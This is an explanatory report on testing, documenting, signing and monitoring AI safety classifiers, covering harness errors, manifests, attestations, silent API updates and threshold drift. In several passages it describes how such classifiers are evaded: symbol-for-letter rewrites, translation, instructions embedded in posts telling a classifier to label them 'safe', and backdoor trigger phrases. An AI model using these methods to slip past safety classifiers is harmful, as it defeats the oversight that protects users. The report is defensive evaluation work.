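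The code that reads the verdict can also be wrong. A program that looks for the word "safe" anywhere in the output will find it in "unsafe". Before the test, the developer can run the code on a few dozen saved outputs, including strange ones, and check the decisions by hand. The record should give the number of unreadable outputs for each class, even if it is zero.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, count an empty chatbot response as a refusal because the company hosting the chatbot may have filtered the answer. This makes sense for measuring whether the user got an answer, but it would be a poor rule for measuring what a separate guard model did, since the guard may not have caused the empty response.

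### A harness that supplied the wrong text

Zhang and colleagues also found a much larger error, which comes from the test harness, the program that feeds items to a classifier and collects its decisions. They tested WildGuard, a guard model that reads text, in four setups of 100 prompts each. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 when the harness gave it the text that a deployed system would receive, and 98 when the harness gave it the underlying request stored in the benchmark.

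A deployed classifier never receives the underlying request, so the second figure doesn't measure how well it would protect a product. A results table could list both figures under the same description, classifier and benchmark. The error also affected the results for the whole system. In the realistic test, 25% to 48% of prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 1% in the other test.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to the published code rather than to carelessness. The reference code for one defence builds every stage from a single field called the prompt, which can't hold two different texts. They found the same problem in four other published harnesses and in the benchmark itself, so a developer who copies the code faithfully will reproduce the error. The size of the error depends on where a defence uses the text, and it had no effect on one of the three kinds of defence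 they compared.

Repeating the test would not have exposed the problem, because a recipe can reproduce a wrong number perfectly. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the data collection, WildGuard again blocked 28 to 30 prompts with one text and 98 with the other. To catch this error, the harness needs separate fields for the stored request and the text it sends, and it should save the exact input that reached the classifier. A reviewer can then compare a few of these inputs with what the product sends.

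### What each field of the run manifest exposes

Behring's prompt-injection project writes a run manifest for every official evaluation. *Manifest schema* lists ten required fields in the third and current version, and two optional ones. Each can expose a particular error if a reader compares it with the rest of the record:

| Field | What it holds | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| `captured_at` | When the run finished | The run took place before the developer fixed the pass rule |
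| `git_sha` | The commit of the project's code | The developer ran different code from the published version |
| `dirty_flag` (optional) | Whether the code had unsaved changes relative to that commit | The commit doesn't match the code that ran |
| `config_hash` | A hash of the training or evaluation settings | Someone changed a setting between two runs |
| `data_revisions` | The commits of the downloaded datasets and models | A public dataset or model has changed since the test |
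| `data_hashes` | Hashes of the output files, including predictions and metrics | Someone edited the results after the run |
| `code_versions` | Versions of the evaluation toolkit and other important libraries | Two versions calculate a metric differently |
| `env` | Versions of Python and the standard data and model libraries | A library update changed the scores |
| `gpu_info` | The number, type and memory of the graphics cards | A small difference in scores comes from the hardware |
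| `cuda_version` (optional) | The version of the software that runs the cards | The cards match but their software doesn't |
| `guardrails` | The outcome of each automatic check, such as the search for leakage | A check failed, or nobody ran it |
| `contamination_flags` | Whether each outside classifier may have trained on the test data | A comparison favours a classifier that has seen the items |

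Two of the field names are misleading. The `guardrails` field is unrelated to guard models, and `data_hashes` covers the files that the run produced, not its input data. The test data appears only as a dataset commit, which identifies the download but not what the project's code then did to it. A bug that drops 50 prompts after the download would leave `data_revisions` unchanged. A hash of the final test items, as the classifier received them, would reveal such changes.

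The dirty flag is easy to record and matters most for official runs, where a false commit would do the most damage. It is optional because those runs are supposed to use clean code. Hu and colleagues keep it with the commit for every run, along with the full configuration. The hash in Behring's manifest can show that two runs used different settings, but not which settings differed.

The table of fields includes neither the threshold nor the random seed, although the first version of the schema had a field for seeds. Both may be in the configuration file, in which case `config_hash` covers them. A release record is safer with separate fields for the threshold, the seed, the hashes of the template and policy text, and the counts of truncated and unreadable items. A reviewer will check these first. The manifest is also a text file that anyone can edit, so it needs a signature before an outsider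 can rely on it.

### Why saved predictions are worth more than totals

A file of predictions, with one row per item, lets readers answer questions that the developer didn't consider when making the results table. Each row needs the item's identifier, a hash of the text that the classifier received, the raw output, the score and the decision. For the invented classifier, the file has 3,600 rows and is small enough to email. It doesn't need to contain any harmful text, because readers can use the identifiers to look up items in the provenance table.

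With this file, a deployer can choose another threshold and recalculate recall and the false-positive rate without running the classifier. A reviewer who disagrees with 20 labels can change them and recount. Someone comparing two versions of the classifier can see which prompts they classify differently, as the no-regression test requires. If a reproduction fails, the file shows which items changed, and the cause may be obvious if, for example, they are all very long.

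Zhang and colleagues relied on saved responses for their main analysis, which measured how many refusals came from the guard model and how many from the chatbot behind it. A table that gives only the total number of refusals isn't enough to separate the two. The guard model always refuses with the same sentence, so they could count exact matches in the saved responses and have a language model identify the chatbot's own refusals among the rest. They didn't have to query the chatbots again, and other teams that saved their responses could do the same with old experiments.

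Hu and colleagues argue more generally that two runs of a system can have the same final answer, cost and number of calls to each model, even if the routing program in one of them accessed information it should not have had yet. A checker who sees only these results has to give both runs the same verdict. When the researchers deliberately corrupted logs and then recalculated the comparisons from the detailed records, 34% of the conclusions about quality and cost changed. Their method assumes that the program writing the log does not falsify it. For a safety classifier that combines a probe with a larger model, the log should record which of the two determined each item's label.

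A recount can catch ordinary slips too. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users would get harmful answers from Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by multiplying two numbers for each type of request:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of this type

For violence and extremism, the printed inputs of 0.806 and 0.0079 give 0.0015, but the printed result is about 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.848 and 0.0593 give 0.0090, but the printed result is about 0.0012. The other two rows are correct. Yu and colleagues may have mixed up the violence and sexual content rows or worked from more detailed data. This matters because the paper uses violence as its example of high exposure, but the printed inputs give a figure about six times higher for sexual content. Readers can catch the discrepancy only because the paper includes the inputs.

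### What a short configuration leaves open

*Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub*, a Red Hat tutorial from September 2026, compares two guardrails against prompt injection. One uses text patterns to find suspicious phrases, and the other uses a small language model called DeBERTa. The printed configuration names a public dataset, the split to use, the prompt and label columns, and which labels should lead to a block or a pass. It does not pin a revision of the dataset, so the same configuration may run a different test if the dataset is updated.

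The commands that fetch the project's code don't specify a commit either, so a reader gets the latest version of the code and the guardrail settings stored with it. The field for acceptable labels is `pass_labels` in the configuration but `allow_labels` in the explanation below it, so a reader who writes a new configuration from the explanation may use a name that the program doesn't recognise. None of this matters much in a tutorial, but someone who copied the example into a release record would need to add a revision for each dataset and a commit for the code.

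The results leave questions open as well:

| | Text patterns | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Attacks blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Acceptable prompts allowed | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Errors | 1 | 1 |

The tutorial doesn't explain whether an error counts as a block, a pass or neither, or whether both guardrails failed on the same prompt. One error is unlikely to change the result, but the same rule would apply to a run with 200 errors. The results also omit the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a confidence bound.

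The share of attacks in the test is also missing, but a reader can calculate it. Accuracy is the average of the second and third rows, weighted by the shares of attacks and acceptable prompts, so either column can be used to calculate the share of attacks, which is about 57%. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would therefore have an accuracy of 57% on this test, six points higher than the text patterns, although Red Hat describes the test as roughly balanced and the text patterns as only marginally better than a coin flip.

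## Tying the record to the classifier that is shipped

A reproduction recipe can show that certain files produce the reported numbers, but not that the product runs those files. A company can test one set of weights and ship another by mistake, or change the threshold a week after release. The record therefore has to connect the test data, weights, code, result and verdict to the files a deployer receives.

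### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

For the invented classifier with a threshold of 0.71, the developer could make two lists of hashes:

```
Manifest A, signed on 1 September, before the test
  a41f...90c2   weights.safetensors
  77be...13d8   tokenizer.json
  c09d...5a61   input-template.txt
  18e2...f7b4   policy-v3.txt
  5f30...2c9e   threshold.txt
  d6a8...41f0   test-items.csv
  92cb...8e35   split-manifest.csv
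  3e74...b01d   pass-rule.txt

Manifest B, signed on 3 September, after the test
  e815...6fa2   manifest-A.txt
  40c7...d938   run-manifest.json
  b25e...07c4   predictions.csv
  6d91...ea5b   results.csv
  f3a0...729d   verdict.txt
```

The developer and the deployer then follow these steps:

1. Before the test, the developer computes the hash of every file in manifest A.
2. The developer signs manifest A with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
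3. The developer sends the signature to a timestamp authority, an outside service that returns its own signed statement of the time.
4. The developer runs the test, lists its output files in manifest B, then signs and timestamps that manifest too. Its first line is the hash of manifest A, and the run manifest identifies the code.
5. The deployer checks both signatures, hashes the files that arrived and compares the results with the lists.

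If someone swaps the weights, the new weights' hash won't match the one in manifest A. If that person also edits manifest A, its signature fails and its hash no longer matches the first line of manifest B. Someone with the private key could sign new versions of both manifests, but the new timestamps would be later, and anyone who kept the originals could prove the change.

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
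|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone hashed it | Who made the file, and when |
| Manifest of hashes | Which exact files the developer listed together | Whether the list is complete |
| Signature | Which key signed the manifest | Whether the signer was honest, or someone stole the key |
| Timestamp | The signature existed by a certain time | What the developer did before then |

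None of these steps shows that the test was sound. Even if half the test items leaked into the training data, every hash can match and every signature can be valid.

The manifests also don't prove that the listed weights produced the listed predictions. A dishonest developer could list one classifier's weights next to a better classifier's predictions, and a reader would have to run the recipe to find out. The first timestamp proves that the pass rule existed by 1 September, but someone could already have run the test in August. To rule that out, someone outside the team would have to hold the test items until the rule was timestamped.

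### Signing a model in practice

A classifier usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would let someone combine the weights of one version with the settings of another. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that prevents this. OMS puts the hashes of all the files in one manifest, which can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets, and the developer signs that manifest. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

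The software that implements this, *model-signing 1.1.1*, follows the fifth step above. According to its documentation, it first checks the signature and then recomputes the files' hashes. A successful check confirms that the files match what the key's holder signed. Maruseac and colleagues write that it confirms the model as "untampered and authentic", but the check will still succeed if someone tampered with the weights before the signing.

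OMS works with several kinds of keys, and some give a reader more assurance than others. Anyone can create a key pair and put a company's name on it, so a reader needs a reliable way to learn whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, ties each signature to an account or an automated process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training software obtains a certificate that names this identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry, provided someone is watching the log.

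Because the certificate expires quickly, a verifier needs proof that the developer signed the file while the certificate was valid. Rekor v1, the first version of Sigstore's log, took the time from its own clock. Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges that outsiders can't verify this clock and that the log's operator could change a recorded time without detection. Rekor v2 uses a separate timestamp authority instead. Sigstore also recommends timestamping the signature rather than the file, because a timestamp on the file wouldn't show when the developer signed it.

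The ship-gate record for a safety classifier should include the attestations and the proof of each log entry, because developers shouldn't rely on the log as an archive. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new log doesn't store attestations, and Sigstore will periodically replace the running log with a new one. Sigstore advises users to keep the attestations and proofs with the signed files.

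Several large software distributors already use these tools. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* (2025) lists the package collections Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, which adopted signed attestations between May 2024 and January 2025, and NVIDIA's model catalogue, which added model signing in July 2025. NVIDIA signs each model version with OMS. Sigstore has also introduced a tool that validates models in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software on their servers. Checking a model there is useful because a file can change after it is downloaded and before the service starts.

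These signatures still mostly cover the model's files. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as the training data sources, the model version and the hardware. Today, a developer can sign a test result by including the result file in the bundle or writing a separate attestation.

### Attestations about the test and the verdict

The usual format for attestations comes from in-toto, a framework for recording how people produce software. CNCF (2025), a foundation that hosts open-source projects, announced in April 2025 that in-toto had reached the foundation's highest maturity level. However, in-toto's maintainers describe its attestation part as still under development.

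Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, an attestation names its subject by hash, gives the type of claim, and then makes the claim. There is already a type for test results, with in-toto fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. Simplified, an attestation for the invented classifier might be:

```
subject:         manifest-A.txt, sha256 e815...6fa2
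type of claim:   test result
result:          passed
configuration:   pass-rule.txt, sha256 3e74...b01d
passed tests:    recall bound, false-positive bound
failed tests:    none
```

The attestation's subject is manifest A because its hash covers the weights, template, policy and threshold together. If the subject were only the weights, the attestation would still match after someone changed the threshold to 0.95. The same problem arises if a classifier depends on another model. An adapter, for example, is a small set of extra weights that works only with one base model. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a group that sets standards for signed media files, advises listing the base model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients of the adapter. An activation probe needs the same treatment because an update to the underlying model can make its threshold unreliable.

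A verifier matches the subject by hash alone, so renaming a file neither breaks an attestation nor transfers it to another file. When an attestation lists hashes from several algorithms, in-toto counts the file as matching if any one hash matches. Listing a SHA-1 hash alongside a SHA-256 hash can therefore weaken the check, because SHA-1 is broken. The producer and the verifier have to agree on which algorithms they accept, and there is no reason to accept SHA-1 for a new record.

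C2PA also suggests listing the training, test and evaluation data with their hashes, so that others can check whether anyone cherry-picked the data. They would need the files to do this, because the hashes only identify the data. In one of the guidance's examples, a model's structure, parameters and training data all have the same hash, presumably as a placeholder. In a real record, this would mean that someone had copied a hash instead of computing it.

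The gate's verdict can have its own attestation. *Verification summary*, part of the SLSA framework for software supply-chain security, defines a format for this. The attestation records the verifier, the time, the policy, the attestations the verifier examined, and the outcome, "PASSED" or "FAILED". The policy entry should include a hash, which for a safety classifier would identify the exact pass rule.

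The format lets a deployer rely on a verdict without seeing the evidence. This is useful if the evidence includes confidential test items, but the deployer has to trust the verifier. SLSA requires users to decide in advance which signer they accept for which verifier. Otherwise, anyone with a valid key could issue a pass.

A safety team would also have to adapt the format. SLSA's standard levels describe how securely software was built, and a classifier can reach the highest level while missing most harmful prompts. The format allows custom values, so the developer could add one such as "EXAMPLE_GUARD_GATE_3" and publish the rule for assigning it.

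### A gate that checks the evidence

A deployer needs a rule for handling these signatures. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate, which checks an artifact before it enters a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment. An artifact can be a model, a dataset, a software package or an adapter.

The gate examines two groups of claims. Training claims cover how the artifact was made: the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. Release claims cover what the artifact is and how to use it safely: its hash, file format, any code inside it, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs. The developer signs the training claims as in-toto attestations and ties them to the artifact's hash, so nobody can reuse them for a different file.

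The gate first checks the format and does not load files in unsafe ways. It then verifies any signatures and attestations and scans the packages and files for malicious code. If the organisation already monitors running software, the gate can also use evidence from that monitoring. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so the team can repackage it in a safer format or ask for a signature. If the model starts unexpected programs or contacts outside servers when the team opens it in an isolated test environment, the gate blocks it.

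Quarantine is a sensible option because missing evidence doesn't prove that a model is bad. Many honest developers don't sign their files, and a gate that could only allow or block would either reject their work or let unsigned files through. Quarantine takes staff time, though, and a team with a long queue may start to approve everything.

The proposal mainly addresses malicious files, and its evaluation claims require only basic checks. For a safety classifier, a deployer could extend it like this:

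| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| All hashes match, the expected key signed both manifests, and the verdict is a pass | Allow |
| The signature, the pass rule or the predictions are missing | Quarantine |
| The verdict is a fail, with a signed waiver for this version | Quarantine until the deployer accepts the risk |
| A hash differs, a signature is invalid, or the verdict is a fail without a waiver | Block |

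Tan and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and they have not yet tested the gate. They plan to measure its coverage as the share of steps in their attack scenarios at which at least one check responds. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the false alarms on harmless files, which they also plan to count, will matter as much. They acknowledge that scans can't reliably find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a rare trigger switches on. A backdoored classifier might pass any harmful prompt that contains a certain phrase. Its hashes would match, its signatures would be valid, and an ordinary test set would probably not contain the phrase.

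### A signed result without a model

CSOAI's *council-safe* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives signed results for a detector but not its weights, so outsiders can't run the model. CSOAI, a British company, built the detector to find "jail escapes", apparently its term for jailbreaks. The three signed results are an accuracy of 0.4789 on jail-escape detection, 1.0 on a test called swag-30, and 0.0 on one called swarm-candidates.

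| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| Has the signed result changed? | Yes, by checking its hash and signature |
| Did CSOAI sign it? | Yes, if the outsider has a reliable copy of CSOAI's public key |
| Did this detector produce the score? | No, because there are no weights to run |
| Does any product use this detector? | No, because there are no files to compare |
| How many attacks does it miss? | Not from the accuracy alone |

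CSOAI hosts the signed results, the instructions for checking them and an online checking tool on its own website. If the company replaced the results and the key together, a first-time visitor would have no way to notice. A dated copy of its results board on Zenodo, an outside research archive, gives some protection against this.

The accuracy figure of 0.4789 is hard to interpret because the page doesn't give the number of test items or the share that are attacks. If half are attacks, a coin flip would do slightly better. If accuracy is the plain share of correct answers, the smallest test that could give this figure has 71 items, with 34 correct. The detector's true accuracy on such prompts could then be between about 36% and 60%. The perfect score on swag-30 has the same problem.

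CSOAI deserves credit for publishing a poor result, and it states that its signed results are "Measurement, not certification". A buyer who saw only the 1.0 and a valid signature could easily miss the difference. For all three scores, the signature shows only that CSOAI's key signed them.

### Classifiers that customers reach through an API

A deployer who downloads a classifier can hash its files, but a customer who sends prompts to a company's server gets only the answers. The company can change the classifier at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much AI companies disclose about such changes. It covers hosted language models and the classifiers and other software around them, but not separate guard-model products.

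Their sample has nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also has seven hosts, which run models from several developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. The scorecard contains 29 questions on version names, changelogs, differences between chatbots and APIs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four further questions apply only to hosts.

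Abraham and Bucknall define the chain of custody as the connection between the model identifier that the API returns, the version that the company evaluated, and the content policy that governed that version. An outsider must be able to trace this connection from public information. The definition leaves out the test data and its labels, but it includes the step from evaluation to deployment, which developers' own records often omit.

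A silent update, in their terms, is a change that materially affects what users experience and that the company doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. An undisclosed change to a safety classifier counts, even if the main model's weights stay the same. If a company lowers its classifier's threshold from 0.71 to 0.60, for example, the model keeps its name, but the service starts to refuse prompts it answered the day before, and the published refusal rate no longer describes the service's behavior.

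The same model can also have different filters on different services. Azure OpenAI applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a safety result from one service may not hold for the other, even for the same version of GPT-5.

### Published evaluations, missing links

The companies publish plenty of safety results, but an outsider can't connect them to the service:

| Practice | Companies |
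|---|---|
| Use version numbers or dates in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publish quantitative safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Document an identifier that customers can fix to one version | 5 of 9 |
| List which version each general name, such as "gpt-5", currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Name the exact version that they evaluated | 1 of 9, partly |
| Let an outsider match a served response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |
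| Tie the content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety scores by category for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI's API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify which of them produced the scores. If an auditor repeated the test on a dated version and got a different result, they wouldn't know whether the model had changed.

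Anthropic is the one partial exception. It uses fixed identifiers and says it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reports the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report risk, but those scores don't describe the version customers use.

Even a model name that identified one exact version would not complete the chain of custody, because the company itself fills in the model field in each response. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifier settings behind a response match the evaluated system. A name may also stay the same when the model changes, as deepseek-chat did through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

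Changelogs fill little of the gap. Eight of the nine companies publish one, but these mostly cover new models and prices, and only two companies flag safety-relevant changes. It is unclear how many document changes in a model's behaviour, because the paper gives the number as four of nine in words but 3/9 in the count beside them.

### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders could look for undisclosed changes by running the same test every week, but Abraham and Bucknall conclude that six of the nine companies restrict this in their terms of service. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services for competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

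The count of six therefore combines one clear ban with five broader restrictions. A university that tests a classifier for a public report differs from a rival company, and some of the companies that wrote the five restrictions might never object to its tests. The uncertainty can still discourage people from testing, especially those without lawyers. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports named benchmarking among its concerns.

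A company can score well on disclosure and still forbid testing. Cohere earned 22 of the 35 points that applied to it, the highest percentage in the sample, but its terms contain the most explicit ban. The researchers propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, which could require testers to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company. Even without such a law, a deployer can negotiate the right to test a classifier and publish the results before it signs a contract.

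### How far to trust the counts

*Silent Updates* is a preprint, and one person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. This matters most for questions of judgement, such as whether a clause on competing products restricts benchmarking.

The zeros in the table are better supported. The researchers tried to disprove each one by searching documentation, archived pages and system cards. They also published more than 270 rows of evidence, each with a source address, an access date and the exact passage, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

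The researchers used only public evidence, which suits their question about what an outsider can verify but reveals little about internal practice. A company that keeps flawless private records would get the same zero as one that keeps none. Meta's API was also partly closed to new users during the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. The researchers accessed many of the documents in May 2026, and the companies may have changed their practices since.

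### Content hashes on a live service

Linking a test record to the deployed model seems feasible, because Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployed version of a model by a content hash and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator can record the hash during a test, and a customer can later request that exact version. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company or host in the sample. Their host score doesn't reflect this advantage, since Replicate gets three points out of four, the same as five other hosts.

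A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. The hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so a content filter that runs elsewhere could change without changing the hash. But Replicate offers fixed, hash-identified versions as a commercial service, which weakens any argument that the technology doesn't allow it.

The provider of a closed classifier could also return the hash of manifest A with every decision. Customers could then compare it with the hash in the signed test result, and the weights would stay secret. The returned hash would still be the provider's own claim, but customers could save the responses, and an auditor with access to the servers could later check whether the files there have the same hash.

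## Stating limitations and the changes that require a new test

Once a deployer has matched the hashes, they know the product runs the tested classifier. They still need to know where that classifier fails and which later changes make its test results out of date.

Many model cards contain a sentence such as "The classifier may misclassify adversarial inputs." This is true of every classifier, so it doesn't help a deployer choose between two of them. A named limitation describes one known failure precisely enough to act on. Suppose the developer of the invented classifier tests one kind of adversarial input, harmful requests with digits or symbols in place of letters, such as "p1ck a l0ck". The vague sentence can then become:

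| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Harmful English prompts with digits or symbols in place of at least two letters |
| Measured size | The classifier misses 40% of them, compared with 5.5% of harmful prompts in the main test |
| Items behind it | 48 misses in a separate set of 120 prompts; the upper 95% bound is 48% |
| Consequence | About two in five such requests reach the main model |
| Workaround | Convert the symbols back to letters first; the classifier then misses 9 of the same 120 |
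| Review date | 1 December, or earlier if the weights or the input template change |

The number of items matters because two misses in five prompts would also give a miss rate of 40%, but with an upper bound of 81%. The workaround needs its own test on acceptable prompts because the conversion would also garble prices and product codes and could cause new false alarms. The review date is needed because attackers change their methods and developers fix old failures.

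### Two published lists of limitations

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the model that reads a written policy, lists two limitations and a response to each. Trained classifiers can still outperform the model, so a developer may prefer to train a dedicated one for complex risks. The model's reasoning is also slow and expensive. To limit the cost of its own internal model of this kind, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what the model reads, and sometimes runs the model in the background so that users don't have to wait.

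These limitations are useful to know because they affect which product a deployer chooses and how they build the system around it. But OpenAI doesn't report how much better the trained classifiers were, on which risks, or how long a verdict takes.

The results section shows another limitation that OpenAI doesn't list. When the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once, it got every label right for only 46.3% of inputs. This is a strict measure, and the much larger GPT-5 model scored lower, at 43.2%. A deployer also needs to know how many policies were given at once, which the report omits. If errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 68% accuracy on each of two policies, or 88% on each of six.

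The model card for Banaxi-Tech's *BananaMind-V2.5-Content-Safety*, a small guard model that cost $3.85 to train, is more generic. Banaxi-Tech warns that the model may misclassify "ambiguous, adversarial, sarcastic, or context-dependent content", but doesn't give an error rate for any of these. The card gives only an overall error rate of 5.12%, without the number of test items or a breakdown into misses and false alarms. If one test item in ten were harmful, a classifier could miss half the harmful items and still have this error rate.

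One limitation on the card is that the developer trained the model only on text, so nobody should use it to classify images. However, the hosting company, FriendliAI, lists images as a supported input on the same page. A deployer who reads only that specification could easily miss the warning.

### Failures found and conditions never tested

A record should separate measured failures from conditions that nobody tested. It also needs a place for tests that found no failures, because a small test can miss a common problem. For the invented classifier, the list might include:

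| Condition | Result | What a deployer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in place of letters | 48 of 120 missed | The classifier often fails here |
| Self-harm | 0 of 40 missed | The miss rate is probably below 7.2% |
| Hindi | Not tested | Nothing |
| Prompts over 512 tokens | Not tested | Nothing |

A sentence such as "performance may be lower in other languages" is too vague, because it could describe a measured drop of two points or a language in which nobody ran a prompt.

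A good result in English is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform in other languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compares rewording instructions in English with translating them. Rewording had little effect on general-purpose models acting as guards. It changed the verdicts of two purpose-built guards, ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, somewhat more often, but translation changed them two to three times as much. Translation had the larger effect on every guard that was affected at all.

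A related test can also give a false impression of coverage. OpenAI reports scores for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages. For the larger version at its highest reasoning setting, they range from 60.2% in Yoruba to 85.3% in Spanish. The test used translated exam questions in a chat, and OpenAI states that the scores don't directly measure classification under a policy. A ship-gate record would therefore list classification in Yoruba as "not tested".

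The same problem arises with hidden instructions. In one chat test, users tried to make the model write a forbidden phrase. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. A post could contain a similar instruction, such as an order to label it "safe", but the chat test doesn't measure how often this would make the classifier mislabel the post.

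### How the share of harmful prompts changes precision

Some limitations depend on the deployer's traffic. The invented classifier passed its gate with a recall of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, but its precision also depends on prevalence, the share of prompts that are harmful:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is prevalence, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The benchmark has 600 harmful and 3,000 acceptable prompts, so one in six is harmful. Real traffic usually contains far fewer:

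| Share of harmful prompts | Correct flags per 100,000 prompts | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (the benchmark) | 15,750 | 500 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 945 | 594 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 599 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 600 | 2% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, human reviewers will see about six false alarms for every correct flag. The ratio could be worse, because the test established only that recall is probably above 92.7% and the false-positive rate below 0.89%. At those bounds, about 9% of flags would be correct.

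The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095% for half the flags to be correct at this prevalence. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes more than 3,100 acceptable prompts with no false alarms, and the benchmark has only 3,000.

Prevalence can also affect the choice between two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the same formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, one detector used alone has a precision of 56.5%, while an ensemble of several has 12.8%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper advises deployers to set thresholds using their own prevalence.

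The developer usually doesn't know each customer's prevalence, so the record should include the formula or a table like the one above. It can also state the consequence: "If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, about 86% of flags are false alarms, so do not suspend an account after a single flag."

### A fixed threshold on a changed model

A classifier's false-positive rate can also change without anyone editing the classifier, as it did for the frozen activation probes in Shire and Kim's study. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. They ran the same test prompts before and after replacing the underlying model.

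The study covered 16 public model updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons. The largest rise in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, which also raised recall from 39.6% to 79.1%. After a later update of the instruction-tuned model, the probe flagged far fewer benign prompts, but its recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons.

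AUROC does not detect these failures because it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose the scores of acceptable prompts follow a standard normal distribution, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 15% of acceptable prompts.

Shire and Kim's label-free check looks for such movements. The deployer keeps the benign prompts that set the threshold, scores them with the new model, and calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores. For threshold T, the estimated false-positive rate is

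1 − Φ((T − m) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The deployer makes the same calculation with the old scores and compares the two rates. The check raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half. In the example above, if the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation rose to 1.2, the estimated rate would go from 1% to 2.6% and trigger an alarm. The deployer needs no new labels because all the stored prompts are already known to be benign.

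Shire and Kim tried the check on 156 measurements from the first half of the study, taken at different layers of the models. They called a measurement damaged if the actual false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved:

| Check | Damaged measurements flagged | Undamaged measurements cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
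| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting flags directly worked about as well as the formula and is easier to explain, so most deployers can do that. The test for any change in the scores is too sensitive because it raises an alarm after almost half of the harmless updates.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the deployer can choose a new threshold using the stored prompts' new scores. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target (between 0.98% and 1.02% for a target of 1%). It didn't always restore recall. For the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, recall ended at 35.1%, below the original 39.6%. The stored prompts must also be trustworthy, because anyone who can alter them can move the threshold.

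### Which of these results were predictions

Shire and Kim label each result "registered" if they wrote down a prediction or rule for it beforehand, and "descriptive" if they wrote none or wrote one too late.

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| How many of the 18 comparisons had a rate that at least doubled or halved | Descriptive |
| How many damaged measurements the label-free check flagged | Descriptive |
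| A new threshold restores the false-positive rate | Descriptive |
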